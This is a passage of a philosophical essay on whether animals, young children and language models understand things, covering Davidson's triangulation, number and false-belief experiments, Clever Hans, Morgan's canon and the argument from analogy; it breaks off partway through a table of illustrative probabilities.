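A surveyor can find the distance to a tower by triangulation, which means measuring its direction from both ends of a base line of known length. Davidson said that if he were bolted to the earth, he might know the direction of many objects but could give no sense to the question of how far away they were. He thought that a solitary creature is in a similar position with respect to truth, because it reacts to the world but has no second point of view to compare with its own. When two creatures react to the same object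 and to each other's reactions, they form a triangle with the object, and language is the base line between them.

Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the idea with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey then sees an example of a wrong response, and the two might develop a way of reacting to wrong responses. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made a mistake.

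Davidson later used triangulation to explain what a thought is about. When a child learns to say "cow", the cause of her response might be the cow, the pattern of light reaching her eyes, or something that happened before there were any cows. If an adult is responding to the same thing, we can trace the causes of both responses outwards to where they meet, at the cow. Ludwig doubts that a second person helps much. When two people watching television cry out at the same moment, their shared causes include the picture on the screen, the signal, the studio and an event on the other side of the world.

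Ludwig also argues that one person can have two points of view at different times. Someone might see what looks like a man on a hillside, walk towards him, and two minutes later see only a small, withered tree. Since men do not turn into trees, he can sensibly conclude that he was wrong before, even though nobody else was there to correct him. And if a second creature were necessary, it might not have to be a speaker. We recognise that Malcolm's dog is mistaken without sharing a language with it. Anyone who objects that the dog cannot be mistaken because it has no thoughts is assuming what Davidson set out to prove.

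Peter Carruthers rejects the claim about surprise. He suggests that a creature can be surprised if it has a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin here" and "there is no coin here", and responds by widening the eyes, raising alertness and directing attention to the pocket. The mechanism compares what the creature believed with what it now perceives, but does not need the information that the creature had a belief.

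Even if thinking did require some awareness of beliefs, that awareness might be simpler than Davidson supposed. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill, 2001) separates two abilities. Someone with the simpler ability knows how people acquire beliefs and what they will do as a result. Someone with the more complex ability also understands why a belief gives a person reason to act that way, which involves understanding that beliefs are true or false. Butterfill compares the first person to someone who gets around town with a map but has no idea that it represents the town, and thinks it works by a kind of magic. Someone with only the simpler ability could know that Molly thinks it is raining and Tom thinks it is not, and could predict which of them will take an umbrella, without understanding that one of them must be wrong.

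### Infants and first words

Davidson accepted that his view applied to babies. He wrote that "neither an infant one week old nor a snail is a rational creature" (quoted on PhilArchive), though he added that the infant will probably become one. Few people would object to this claim about a week-old baby, but his view is harder to accept for older children.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, uses research on children to argue that one of Davidson's two premises is false. The premises are that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe it. Yet most children fail the standard false-belief tests, like the story of the moved book, until they are about four. If having the concept of belief requires passing those tests,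 young children have beliefs before they have the concept, and the first premise is false. Some psychologists think that the standard tests are too hard and that infants already understand false beliefs. If they are right, children have the concept before they have language, and the second premise is false.

Davidson may have meant something less demanding, such as a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. But he treated surprise as the sign of that grasp, and Roskies points out that five-month-old infants look longer when a toy they expected to see is missing. A defender of Davidson could deny that looking longer is real surprise, perhaps because a mechanism like the one Carruthers describes would explain it. The same mechanism might also explain an adult's surprise about the coin, though, and then surprise would not show that believers need the concept of belief.

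Davidson's view also makes it hard to explain how anyone learns a first language. To learn the word "cup", a child apparently has to notice what an adult is looking at, remember which sound went with which thing, and want something the word will help her get. If she had no beliefs or desires until she could speak, she would have to learn her first words without doing any of this. Davidson could say that the earliest learning is conditioning, which links sounds to things without any thought, and that thinking develops out of it. He wrote in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997) that we lack a good way of describing what comes between the two.

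In an essay on Alan Turing's test for machine thought, which appears in Davidson (2004), *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson also wrote that "thoughtfulness" is surely a matter of degree in a developing child. A toddler with fifty words could therefore have partial understanding. But he denied that understanding could begin before communication does, and his arguments for that are the weakest part of his case.

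The more modest claim that only some kinds of understanding require language is easier to defend. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect his master to beat him, but not to beat him tomorrow. Searle thinks that no creature without language can think about money, marriages, days of the week or events long before its birth. If that is right, a dog's lack of language limits what he can understand, but he can still understand some things.

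### Rearranging thoughts

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test that doesn't mention language, though speakers seem much more likely to pass it. His generality constraint holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Someone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep should be able to think that the cat is asleep. On this view, thoughts contain concepts, and having a concept means being able to use it in other thoughts. A creature that could combine "hungry" only with "cat" would have a single fixed response to hungry cats instead of two concepts.

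This raises a doubt about Malcolm's dog. If he can think that he is chasing a cat, he should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, and perhaps he cannot. Elisabeth Camp argues on such grounds that few animals have thoughts with the structure that our sentences about them suggest, though she does not conclude that they have no thoughts. In the collection that Lurz edited, she discusses Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's claim that baboons need a language-like system of thought to keep track of their complicated social lives. Camp thinks people have too quickly assumed that thoughts must resemble either sentences or pictures, since a map is neither. We can rearrange a map's parts to show the church in different places, but no arrangement will show that the church is either here or there.

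Carruthers, by contrast, argues in the same collection that even invertebrates have concepts. He thinks Evans asks for too much, and that a creature has a concept if it can use that concept in some other thoughts, even if it can't combine it with every other concept it has. Honeybees are a good example, because they can use their dances to tell other bees about different resources in different places. Carruthers also considers the suggestion that only slow, reflective reasoning counts as thinking, so that animals have mere "proto-thoughts". He replies that cognitive scientists might as well call the distinctively human kind "faux-thoughts".

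Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "concept". Camp and Carruthers can agree that a bee recombines a few elements, a baboon more and a person far more still. Animals have concepts of limited flexibility if an element needs only some freedom to recombine to count as a concept. If it needs complete freedom, we would need another name for what animals have, including whatever leads the dog to the oak.

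### What Davidson's conditions imply for language models

Large language models and dogs have roughly opposite strengths. A model can write that the cat went up the oldest tree, that the dog chased the cat or that the cat chased the dog. It can also explain that trees need water and that the dog's belief was false. But a model that works only with text has never seen or chased a cat. The model therefore does better than the dog if the criterion for understanding is language, but worse if it is perception and action, while a three-year-old has some ability in both.

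A person can credit a dog with some understanding because of what it perceives and does without committing herself to any view about a chatbot, which makes the argument from consistency harder to state. But she can't dismiss the chatbot merely because it lacks the dog's abilities, unless she can explain why lacking perception matters more than lacking language. Someone who thinks understanding requires both perception and language can consistently deny it to the dog and to the text-only chatbot. Davidson held a view of this kind.

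In two essays from 1990, Davidson argued that a machine could in principle think, because it does not matter how a thinker came into being or what it is made of. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. But he held that a thinking machine would need a wide network of beliefs. A computer of the time could report that a flight left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it did not know what a flight was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. Today's language models can answer questions about these things. If their answers express beliefs, the models meet the requirement for a wide network of beliefs far better than any dog does. They can also discuss false beliefs, which is at least outward evidence that they have the concept of belief.

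The harder question is whether the answers express beliefs. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees only the words, not how they connect with things. A programmer who understood English might have arranged the words to make sense to us, even though the machine meant nothing by them. To find out whether the machine meant anything, the interrogator would have to bring it into the open and watch how it responded to objects they could both perceive.

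Davidson thought even that would not be enough, because meaning also depends on history. Someone might program a machine with a camera to produce the sentence "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If the machine had never dealt with dogs before, he thought, it would not mean dog by "dog". He applied the same standard to people. If lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of Davidson, the copy would seem to recognise his friends, but it would have no thoughts, because it would have no history with the things those thoughts were supposed to be about.

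A model trained only on text therefore probably fails Davidson's test. Its use of "dog" is connected to dogs only through the people who wrote about them, and Davidson thought that understanding a language requires many connections between one's own words and one's own experiences. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, applies Davidson's objection to recent language models and concludes that they have not overcome it, because thought in Davidson's sense is social and depends on interaction in a shared world. Models that also process images come closer, because a user and a model can respond to the same photograph and correct each other's descriptions of it, which partly resembles triangulation. However, most of the model's vocabulary will still have come from text.

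How much that matters depends on whether thought requires a history of triangulation. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. If Montminy is right, the swamp copy might have thoughts from the start, and a model's unusual history would matter less than what it can do now.

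Another part of Davidson's philosophy is more favourable to language models. He was an interpretationist. Roughly, he thought a creature has beliefs and desires if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as a rational creature that has them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this idea to cases where a model invents a name and uses it to refer to something. The model cannot simply be passing on what some human author meant by the name, since no author ever used it. The paper argues that it is easier to explain what the model does by crediting it with beliefs, desires and intentions than by describing how it works inside. Anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have such states. But the same reasoning also supports crediting the dog with beliefs. As Roskies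 points out, we can interpret much of what animals do, and interpretationism by itself gives no reason to count only speech.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model lacks language in the sense that mattered to Davidson, however good its sentences are, and therefore lacks the advantage it seems to have over animals. Their conclusion depends on the claim about intentions, which an interpretationist would dispute.

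Interpreters can also look inside a language model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's method, which works out beliefs and meanings from behaviour, with that of the philosopher David Lewis, who started from all the physical facts about a person. The paper proposes to work out an AI system's attitudes from its computations and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Davidson would have insisted on including the surroundings, since he thought a program alone could never show what a machine's words were about. A machine that had learned many of its words by handling things alongside people who corrected it would come closer than any dog to meeting his conditions.

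## How limited understanding is tested in children and animals

Davidson thought only speech could show what a creature believes. Psychologists who work with toddlers and animals have little or no speech to go on, so they set up situations in which a creature that understands something should behave differently from one that doesn't. They then argue about whether anything else could have caused the behaviour. The criteria in premise 2 of the argument from consistency come from experiments like these.

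### The give-a-number task

In the give-a-number task, an experimenter puts a pile of toys in front of a child and asks for a certain number of them, often on behalf of a puppet. The three-year-old with the fistful of blocks would do badly at it. In *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025) found 210 articles on experiments with the task, covering more than 15,000 children.

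Karen Wynn made the task famous with two papers in 1990 and 1992. She found that children learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time. A "one-knower" gives one toy when asked for one, but grabs some toys when asked for any larger number. A few months later she becomes a two-knower, and then a three-knower. Throughout, she can recite the number words in order, much as she might recite the alphabet. Then she seems to learn all the other words at once, and can give as many toys as she can count. Psychologists call her a cardinal-principle knower (a plainer name is "full counter"), because she understands that the last word of a count tells you how many things there are. The children in Wynn's data took about a year to get from "one" to full counting, and most finished at around three and a half.

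Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, tested which number words 50 children aged two to four understood. All the children could count to at least six. A Kermit the Frog puppet asked for one toy dinosaur, then for more, up to six. To get credit for "three", a child had to give three toys at least two-thirds of the time when Kermit asked for three, and no more than half as often when he asked for another number. Without the second condition, a child who always gave three toys would seem to know the word. Seven children knew none of the words, seven knew only "one", ten knew "two", eight knew "three", three knew "four", and 15 were full counters.

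The children also differed in how they handled mistakes. Sometimes a child gave the wrong number of toys but then counted them correctly. The experimenter reminded her what Kermit wanted and asked her to fix it. Seven of the ten full counters who made this mistake always added or removed toys as needed. Of the 19 other children, 11 never did, and the most common response was to leave the toys alone and insist that the number was right. Some of Wynn's children changed their count instead of the number of toys, by counting three toys as "one, two, five" when Wynn had asked for five.

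We can therefore say quite precisely what a two-knower understands, which is unusual for partial understanding, though the boundary is less sharp than the label implies. In *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026) showed 143 children pairs of pictures and asked questions like "Which has four ducks?", so a child who guessed would be right half the time. When at least one picture showed a number within the child's level, the children were right 88% of the time. When the smaller number was one or two above their level, they were right 57% of the time, and beyond that 51%. A two-knower may have a faint idea of "three" or "four", but apparently none of "eight".

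The levels look sharp partly because of how the tests are scored. Wege and colleagues found that only about half of the studies that sort children into levels check whether a child gives the same number of toys in response to other requests, so a child classed as a two-knower in one laboratory could be classed as a three-knower in another. Some children can give five toys but not six or seven, which counts against the idea that children learn all the numbers after "four" at once. Wynn's timetable may also be too fast. *Acquiring the Cardinal Knowledge of Number Words*, a Belgian study that tested 213 children once and followed another 34 over time, found that the process took far longer than she had reported.

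Full counters can find out by counting that there are ten things, but some have not yet learned roughly what ten things look like. In *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, Le Corre and Carey (2007) showed 116 children cards with up to ten circles for about a second, too briefly to count, and asked them to guess how many there were. Children who were not yet full counters gave no larger numbers for ten circles than for six, and neither did 30 of the 71 full counters. Those 30 were on average about five months younger than the other full counters.

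Animals can have a different part of the ability. In *One-to-one correspondence without language* (Koopman, Arre and colleagues, 2019), baboons chose between two stores of food. They chose better when the experimenters put the food out in a way that drew attention to the match between items in the two stores. The researchers credit the baboons with "at least a partial understanding" of the principle that two sets are equal if each item in one pairs off with exactly one item in the other.

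### Competence and performance

A child may fail a test even though she has the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, what someone can do under good conditions, from performance, what they do on a particular test. In the give-a-number task, a child has to understand number words, but she also has to remember the request while she counts, move the toys as she goes, and stop at the right word. These additional requirements are called auxiliary demands.

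Rochel Gelman and Charles Gallistel argued in 1978 that children have the principles of counting before they have the number words, and use those principles to learn the words. If so, Wynn's two-knowers might understand counting but find her task too hard. In 1993 Gelman tried an easier task, in which she showed children cards with stickers on them and asked, "What's on this card?" Between 70% and 90% of her young three-year-olds passed, as did 60% of the two-and-a-half-year-olds for numbers up to five. But she passed any child who gave a correct count and a matching answer on at least half the cards, and she did not test the same children on Wynn's task.

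Le Corre and colleagues gave both tasks to the same 50 children, and 33 came out at the same level on each. Twelve did better on the cards and five did worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No child below the level of "three" was a full counter on the easier task. After counting correctly on cards with four or more stickers, full counters gave an answer that matched the last word of their count 99% of the time, compared with 68% for three- and four-knowers, 6% for two-knowers and zero for one-knowers. Only seven one- and two-knowers gave both a count and an answer on these cards, so the lowest figures rest on very little data. Still, a child who counts five apples correctly and then gives a different number does not seem to be struggling with the demands of the task. The case is less clear for the three- and four-knowers, four of whom were classed as full counters on the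 cards.

Voudouris and colleagues attribute dogs' early failures with hidden food to the moving container. Corsin Müller and colleagues tested this explanation in 2014 and found that dogs did worse when the reward was carried in a device, even when they could see which hiding place it went to. So the device caused trouble even in a test that did not require dogs to work out an unseen movement.

Holly Miller, Thomas Zentall and colleagues had already avoided the problem in 2009. They hid food in one of two containers at opposite ends of a beam and turned the beam. After a quarter turn, the dogs chose the container with the food. They failed when they could not see which way the beam had turned, so they were not simply smelling the food. They also failed after a half turn, when the empty container stood where the full one had been. But they succeeded when the beam stayed still and someone led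 them round to the other side. The researchers concluded that the half turn created a conflict that hid what the dogs could do.

When an animal fails a test, a researcher who wants to believe it has the ability can always blame the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes this problem in work on whether chimpanzees understand what others see, where researchers have often responded to bad results by changing the experiment and keeping the hypothesis. Blaming the test was reasonable in the case of the dogs because it led to a testable prediction that they would do better without the moving container. If they had done just as badly, it would have been natural to conclude that they lacked the ability.

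### False belief in children

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story much like the one about the moved book. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. None of the three-year-olds consistently pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left the chocolate, but 57% of children aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. The usual passing age of about four comes from simpler versions of the story. Researchers usually also ask where the chocolate was at first and where it is now, so that they don't count a child who has lost track of the story as misunderstanding what Maxi believes.

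The younger children aren't guessing, since they mostly point to where the chocolate really is, as if Maxi must know what they know. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of false belief and found that some changes made the task easier, such as presenting the move as a trick on the character. These changes helped children of all ages by about the same amount, so the older ones stayed ahead. As with counting, the demands of the test seem to explain only part of the younger children's failure.

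Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon challenged this view in 2005 with a test that needs no words. In the test, 56 infants, all 15 months old, watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some versions the toy then moved to the other box when she could not see it. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the woman, who had missed the move, reached for the box that now held the toy. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants already expect people to act on false beliefs, which would mean that three-year-olds fail the story because of its auxiliary demands. Perner and others replied that the infants might only have learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

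More seriously, several findings of this kind have failed to replicate. Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported in 2018 that when they repeated four well-known tests of where people look just before a character acts, only one reliably gave the original result. That result also disappeared once they removed flaws in the test's design. Another team gave two-year-olds a set of wordless tests and found little sign that children who did well on one also did well on the others. Doubts like these led ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment together, to return to the simpler question of whether toddlers' anticipatory looks differ depending on whether a person knows where an object has gone. A looking test that can't detect that difference couldn't show whether toddlers understand false beliefs.

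The ability of four-year-olds is about as well established as anything in child psychology. The claim about infants has much weaker support, so a different infant ability would be a better example of partial understanding.

### False belief and pretence in apes

Apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests before 2016, when Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a man watches a person in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. The man leaves, and Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away. When the man returns to look for Kong, he pauses before choosing a haystack. Thirty apes glanced at one of the haystacks before he chose, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he had last seen Kong. In a second film, with an object hidden in a box, 17 of 22 apes looked first at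 the place where the man had last seen the object. Kong and the object were gone by the time the man searched, so the apes were not just looking at the true hiding place.

The numbers are modest, and the method closely resembles that of the infant tests that failed to replicate. A 2019 follow-up by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues is more persuasive because of its control. It used a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had examined it close up and found it transparent, while others had examined one that really was opaque. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man stands behind such a barrier while someone moves an object he wants. Only the apes who had found the barrier opaque looked in anticipation at the place where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. Every ape saw the man do the same things, so this result is hard to explain by saying that apes only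 track behaviour, though some researchers still explain it that way.

How apes help others can also show what they understand. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. One of them, Kanzi, had learned from an early age to communicate with people by pointing to symbols.

Kanzi was also the only subject of a study of pretence that Amalia Bastos and Krupenye published in 2026. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty, transparent cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the right cup about two-thirds of the time, well above chance over so many trials. When he could choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he usually took the real one, which suggests that he didn't think the pretend juice was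 real. The study is good evidence that one ape could keep track of something he knew was not there, but it doesn't show whether apes without Kanzi's upbringing could do so.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for trickery and found none, and Hans often answered correctly when von Osten was not there.

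The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how the horse Hans was getting his answers by changing what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the person holding the card could see the number, and 8% of the time when the person could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. They were unaware of these movements. Pfungst later took the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number, and found that he could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

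The horse Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he was responding to cues that people gave him unintentionally. Voudouris and colleagues call the story a cornerstone of research on animal minds, and it influences how researchers now design experiments. Where they can, researchers make sure that whoever is with the animal doesn't know the right answer, or they put that person behind a screen. They often have someone score the recordings without knowing which answer would be correct. Showing films to apes also helps, because an actor in a film can't respond to the ape who is watching.

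The same worry applies to children. Silver and colleagues tested families by video call, and parents reported which picture their child had pointed to, either aloud or by holding up fingers. A parent who knew the answer could have nudged the child or misreported the choice. Few parents seem to have done either, because the children did no better than chance on the larger numbers, which their parents knew.

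### Morgan's canon

Ten years before the commission examined Hans, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed the rule that we must not explain what an animal does by "a higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could explain it. The rule became known as Morgan's canon, and students of animal behaviour still learn it.

*The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005) shows that Morgan based his canon on evolution, though people often take it to mean that the simplest explanation is the best. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so an animal may be at a stage where it has only the lower ones, and we need evidence before we credit it with more. Morgan admitted that it can be simpler to say that an animal reasoned something out than to trace a long history of trial and error. "But surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion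 of its truth," he wrote. In 1903 he added that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

Karin-D'Arcy illustrates Morgan's canon with a driver who moves off when the light turns green. He may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, he may have learned what other road users expect of him, or he may only have learned that people honk if he stays put. All three would make him drive off, so we can't tell which is true by watching him. Morgan would have us accept the honking explanation until further tests rule it out. We probably wouldn't do this with a human driver, because we have plenty of other evidence that people understand traffic lights, and Morgan's 1903 addition lets us consider such evidence.

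According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now reject the canon. Some object that nobody has a clear scale for ranking explanations as higher or lower. In practice the lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. But models of associative learning are now sophisticated enough to cover standard examples of thinking, and an animal may well use both association and thinking. Critics also object to the argument that association is the safer guess because it is so widespread among animals. If scientists choose association whenever both explanations fit, it will look widespread even if it isn't.

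The canon also guards only against crediting animals with too much understanding. It would have stopped people from believing that Hans could do arithmetic, but not from denying that dogs can keep track of hidden food. Karin-D'Arcy defends it partly because she thinks psychologists are biased towards human explanations. They know more about humans than about any other species, so they tend to start from the human explanation and ask others to disprove it, relying on small samples and few repeated experiments. Her complaint is reasonable, but it is a better argument for being equally careful about both explanations than for preferring the lower one by default.

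When two explanations fit equally well, it is usually better to look for a case where they predict different things. Crows drop nuts on roads and come back for the cracked ones, and people used to say that they were using cars as nutcrackers. In 1997, Daniel Cristol and colleagues tested this by checking whether crows were more likely to drop a nut when a car was coming, and found that they were not. The crows seem to have been using the road as a hard surface, a conclusion that did not require a general rule about higher faculties.

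### The criteria in use

Experimenters often use these criteria, though they have no official checklist. Each criterion applies to a particular ability, and a child or animal can meet it partly, as a two-knower does with numbers.

- Transfer to new cases. Someone who understands a thing should be able to use it in situations she hasn't practised. *How Counting Represents Number* tested 73 children aged two to four. Many who could give only the smaller numbers of toys were competent at counting, and knew that the last word was the right reply to "how many?" But only those who could give every number tested understood that adding one object takes you to the next word in the list. Parents teach children to count and to repeat the last word, but seldom drill them on what happens to the word when one more toy goes into the box.

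- Resistance to irrelevant changes. It should not matter who asks the question or what colour the toys are. Hans failed by this standard, since a horse who could add would not have needed a questioner who knew the answer. The difficulty lies in deciding what is irrelevant. The moving container seemed a trivial detail to the people who designed the test for dogs, but it was not trivial to the dogs.

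- Agreement across different tests. If an ability is real, tests with different auxiliary demands should usually give the same verdict, and so should the same test in another laboratory. Published results can exaggerate the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey in which 210 researchers on animal minds estimated how many of their studies reach print. The median answer was 80%, but 23 of them said half or fewer, and some had left studies unpublished because the results were negative or uninteresting.

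- A characteristic pattern of errors. Many different processes can produce a right answer, but fewer will produce the same mistakes. Alex Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend what they call signature testing, which means looking at an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. A three-year-old who always points to where the chocolate really is tells us more about how she thinks than one who points at random. The pattern need not match an adult's to be informative.

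- Exclusion of simpler explanations. Smell, unconscious cues from the experimenter and habits learned by reward are the usual suspects, and a good experiment includes a condition in which each of them would lead to a different result. Nobody can exclude every alternative, because some will not have occurred to anyone yet. The philosopher Julian Reiss holds that the support for a hypothesis depends on how many of its rivals we have eliminated and how plausible those rivals were.

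## Inferring minds by analogy and by best explanation

Experiments with children and animals record behaviour, such as pointing, glancing or handing over toys, but cannot directly observe any understanding behind it. Anyone who says that a child or a dog understands something is therefore making an inference, usually defended in one of two ways. One argument is that the creature resembles us, and we know our own minds directly. The other is that understanding best explains the creature's behaviour. The choice of argument affects how much of the case could also be made for a chatbot.

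### The argument from analogy

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the walking and speaking figures around him had minds. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes, was that they have bodies like his and behave in ways that, in his own case, he knows feelings cause. Applied to pain, the argument runs like this:

1. When I burn my hand, I cry out and pull it away, and I know from experience that pain makes me do so.
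2. Someone else, with a body like mine, touches a hot pan, cries out and pulls her hand away.
3. So she is probably in pain too.

In 1882, George Romanes, who collected the stories about vengeful foxes, turned this into a method for studying animals. Daniel Povinelli (2001) quotes his description in *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes of an Evolutionary Experiment*. Romanes started from what he knew of his own mind and the actions it prompted, and inferred "by analogy" what went on in the minds of other organisms when they acted. Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, gave the principle a general form. Suppose that whenever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. Then if we observe B when we cannot observe whether A is present, A is probably present too. I can observe both my thirst and my drinking, but only your drinking,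 so I infer that you are thirsty.

The best-known weakness of this argument is that it generalises from one case. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000) remarks that his owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that you own one. I have felt pain and cried out thousands of times, but that doesn't help much, because all those examples come from the same mind.

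Alec Hyslop replied that one case can be enough to establish a causal link. A chemist who has melted one sample of pure tin can predict when the next will melt. But Hyslop warned against assuming that like effects have like causes, since your cry might have a purely physical cause. He preferred the principle that like causes have like effects. If certain states of my body cause my pain, the same states of your body should cause pain in you. The argument then depends on how similar our bodies are, so it works well for other people, less well for dogs and hardly at all for computers.

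People who use the argument from analogy for animals usually assume that other humans have minds, so they start with billions of cases instead of one. However, Allen-Hermanson, in *Animal Consciousness*, points out that if we can know about other people's minds without an analogy, it is unclear why we need one for animals. It is also hard to decide which similarities matter, and if we already knew which features go with having a mind, we would have little left to infer. For example, a dog has eyes and a brain but cannot talk, and Descartes thought the lack of speech outweighed these similarities.

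### The same behaviour from different causes

Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone (2000), in *Toward a Science of Other Minds*, made a different objection, that the same behaviour may have different causes in chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees deceive their rivals, bear grudges and make up after fights. When people do such things, they often think about what others know or want, but this doesn't show that chimpanzees do too. A chimpanzee who hides food from a rival must anticipate what the rival will do. He could do this by remembering how other chimpanzees have behaved after facing food, without any idea that they see it or know where it is.

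The objection applies only to second-order mental states, which are thoughts about someone's thoughts. Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone accept that chimpanzees have minds, and their objection is consistent with a chimpanzee understanding where food is.

They also doubt that we know what causes our own behaviour. They think that our thoughts about other people's minds sometimes guide us, but that many of these thoughts are just convenient descriptions of behaviour that would have happened anyway. Suppose you pass a crowd of people looking up, look up yourself, and then explain that you wanted to know what they had seen. Babies also look where others are looking, long before they can give any such explanation. If your thought about the crowd didn't cause you to look up, a chimpanzee doing the same is poor evidence that he had a similar thought.

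Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone expected readers to accuse them of a double standard, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*. It seems unfair to explain the same behaviour one way in humans and another way in apes, especially as the two species are so closely related. They answer that evolution could have produced just this situation, and suggest that deception, grudges and reconciliation were fully developed in primates long before any of our ancestors could think about minds. In their view, when humans acquired that ability, they began to interpret their old behaviour in a new way, and now they can't help interpreting chimpanzees in the same way. Close relatives can differ in such things. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, mention that some bats find their way by echoes while their nearest relatives do not.

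This answers the charge of a double standard well. It gives a reason for treating the species differently, and it also applies to humans, since it implies that the older mechanisms still produce much of what we do. But it shows only that chimpanzees might lack thoughts about minds. A critic of chatbots could answer the same charge by describing a process that produces sensible sentences without understanding, but would then need evidence that chatbots work that way.

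The philosopher Colin Allen (2002), in *A Skeptic's Progress*, accuses Povinelli of a double standard of his own. Povinelli's chimpanzees had grown up without adults in a bare enclosure, and reviewers suspected that they understood tools less well than wild chimpanzees do. Povinelli answered that his chimpanzees had no trouble learning to use tools. Allen points out that Povinelli is here inferring similar minds from similar behaviour, which he rejects when other people compare chimpanzees with humans. Allen also thinks that the attack on the argument from analogy achieves little, because nobody should have taken that argument for a proof. If an experiment shows that chimpanzees and children learn differently, we have more behaviour to compare and should change our estimate of how alike their minds are.

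### Inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason, although nobody can see one. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we can believe in other minds on the same basis. The argument doesn't start from my own case, so it avoids the objection about generalising from one mind. It can also apply to creatures that look and behave very differently from us.

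In its simplest form, the idea is that behaviour supports understanding to the extent that it is more probable with understanding than without it. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, states the general rule, called the law of likelihood. Evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 precisely when

Pr(E | H1) > Pr(E | H2),

where Pr(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. The larger the first probability is relative to the second, the stronger the support. Behaviour that is equally probable either way is no evidence at all, however clever it looks.

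In Povinelli's own experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. At first they often begged from someone with a bucket over her head. With practice they improved, which might mean that they had come to understand seeing. Or they might have learned a set of rules: beg from the person whose body faces you, if both do, choose the one whose face is visible, and if both faces are visible, choose the one whose eyes are visible.

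To distinguish these explanations, the researchers had one person turn her back and look at the chimpanzee over her shoulder, while the other faced the chimpanzee with her eyes closed. A chimpanzee who understood seeing should beg from the person looking over her shoulder, while one who followed the rules should beg from the person with closed eyes. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

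| What the chimpanzee does | Probability if it understands seeing | Probability if it follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both people face it, and it begs from the one with open eyes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One person looks over her shoulder, and it begs from the other, who faces it with closed eyes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

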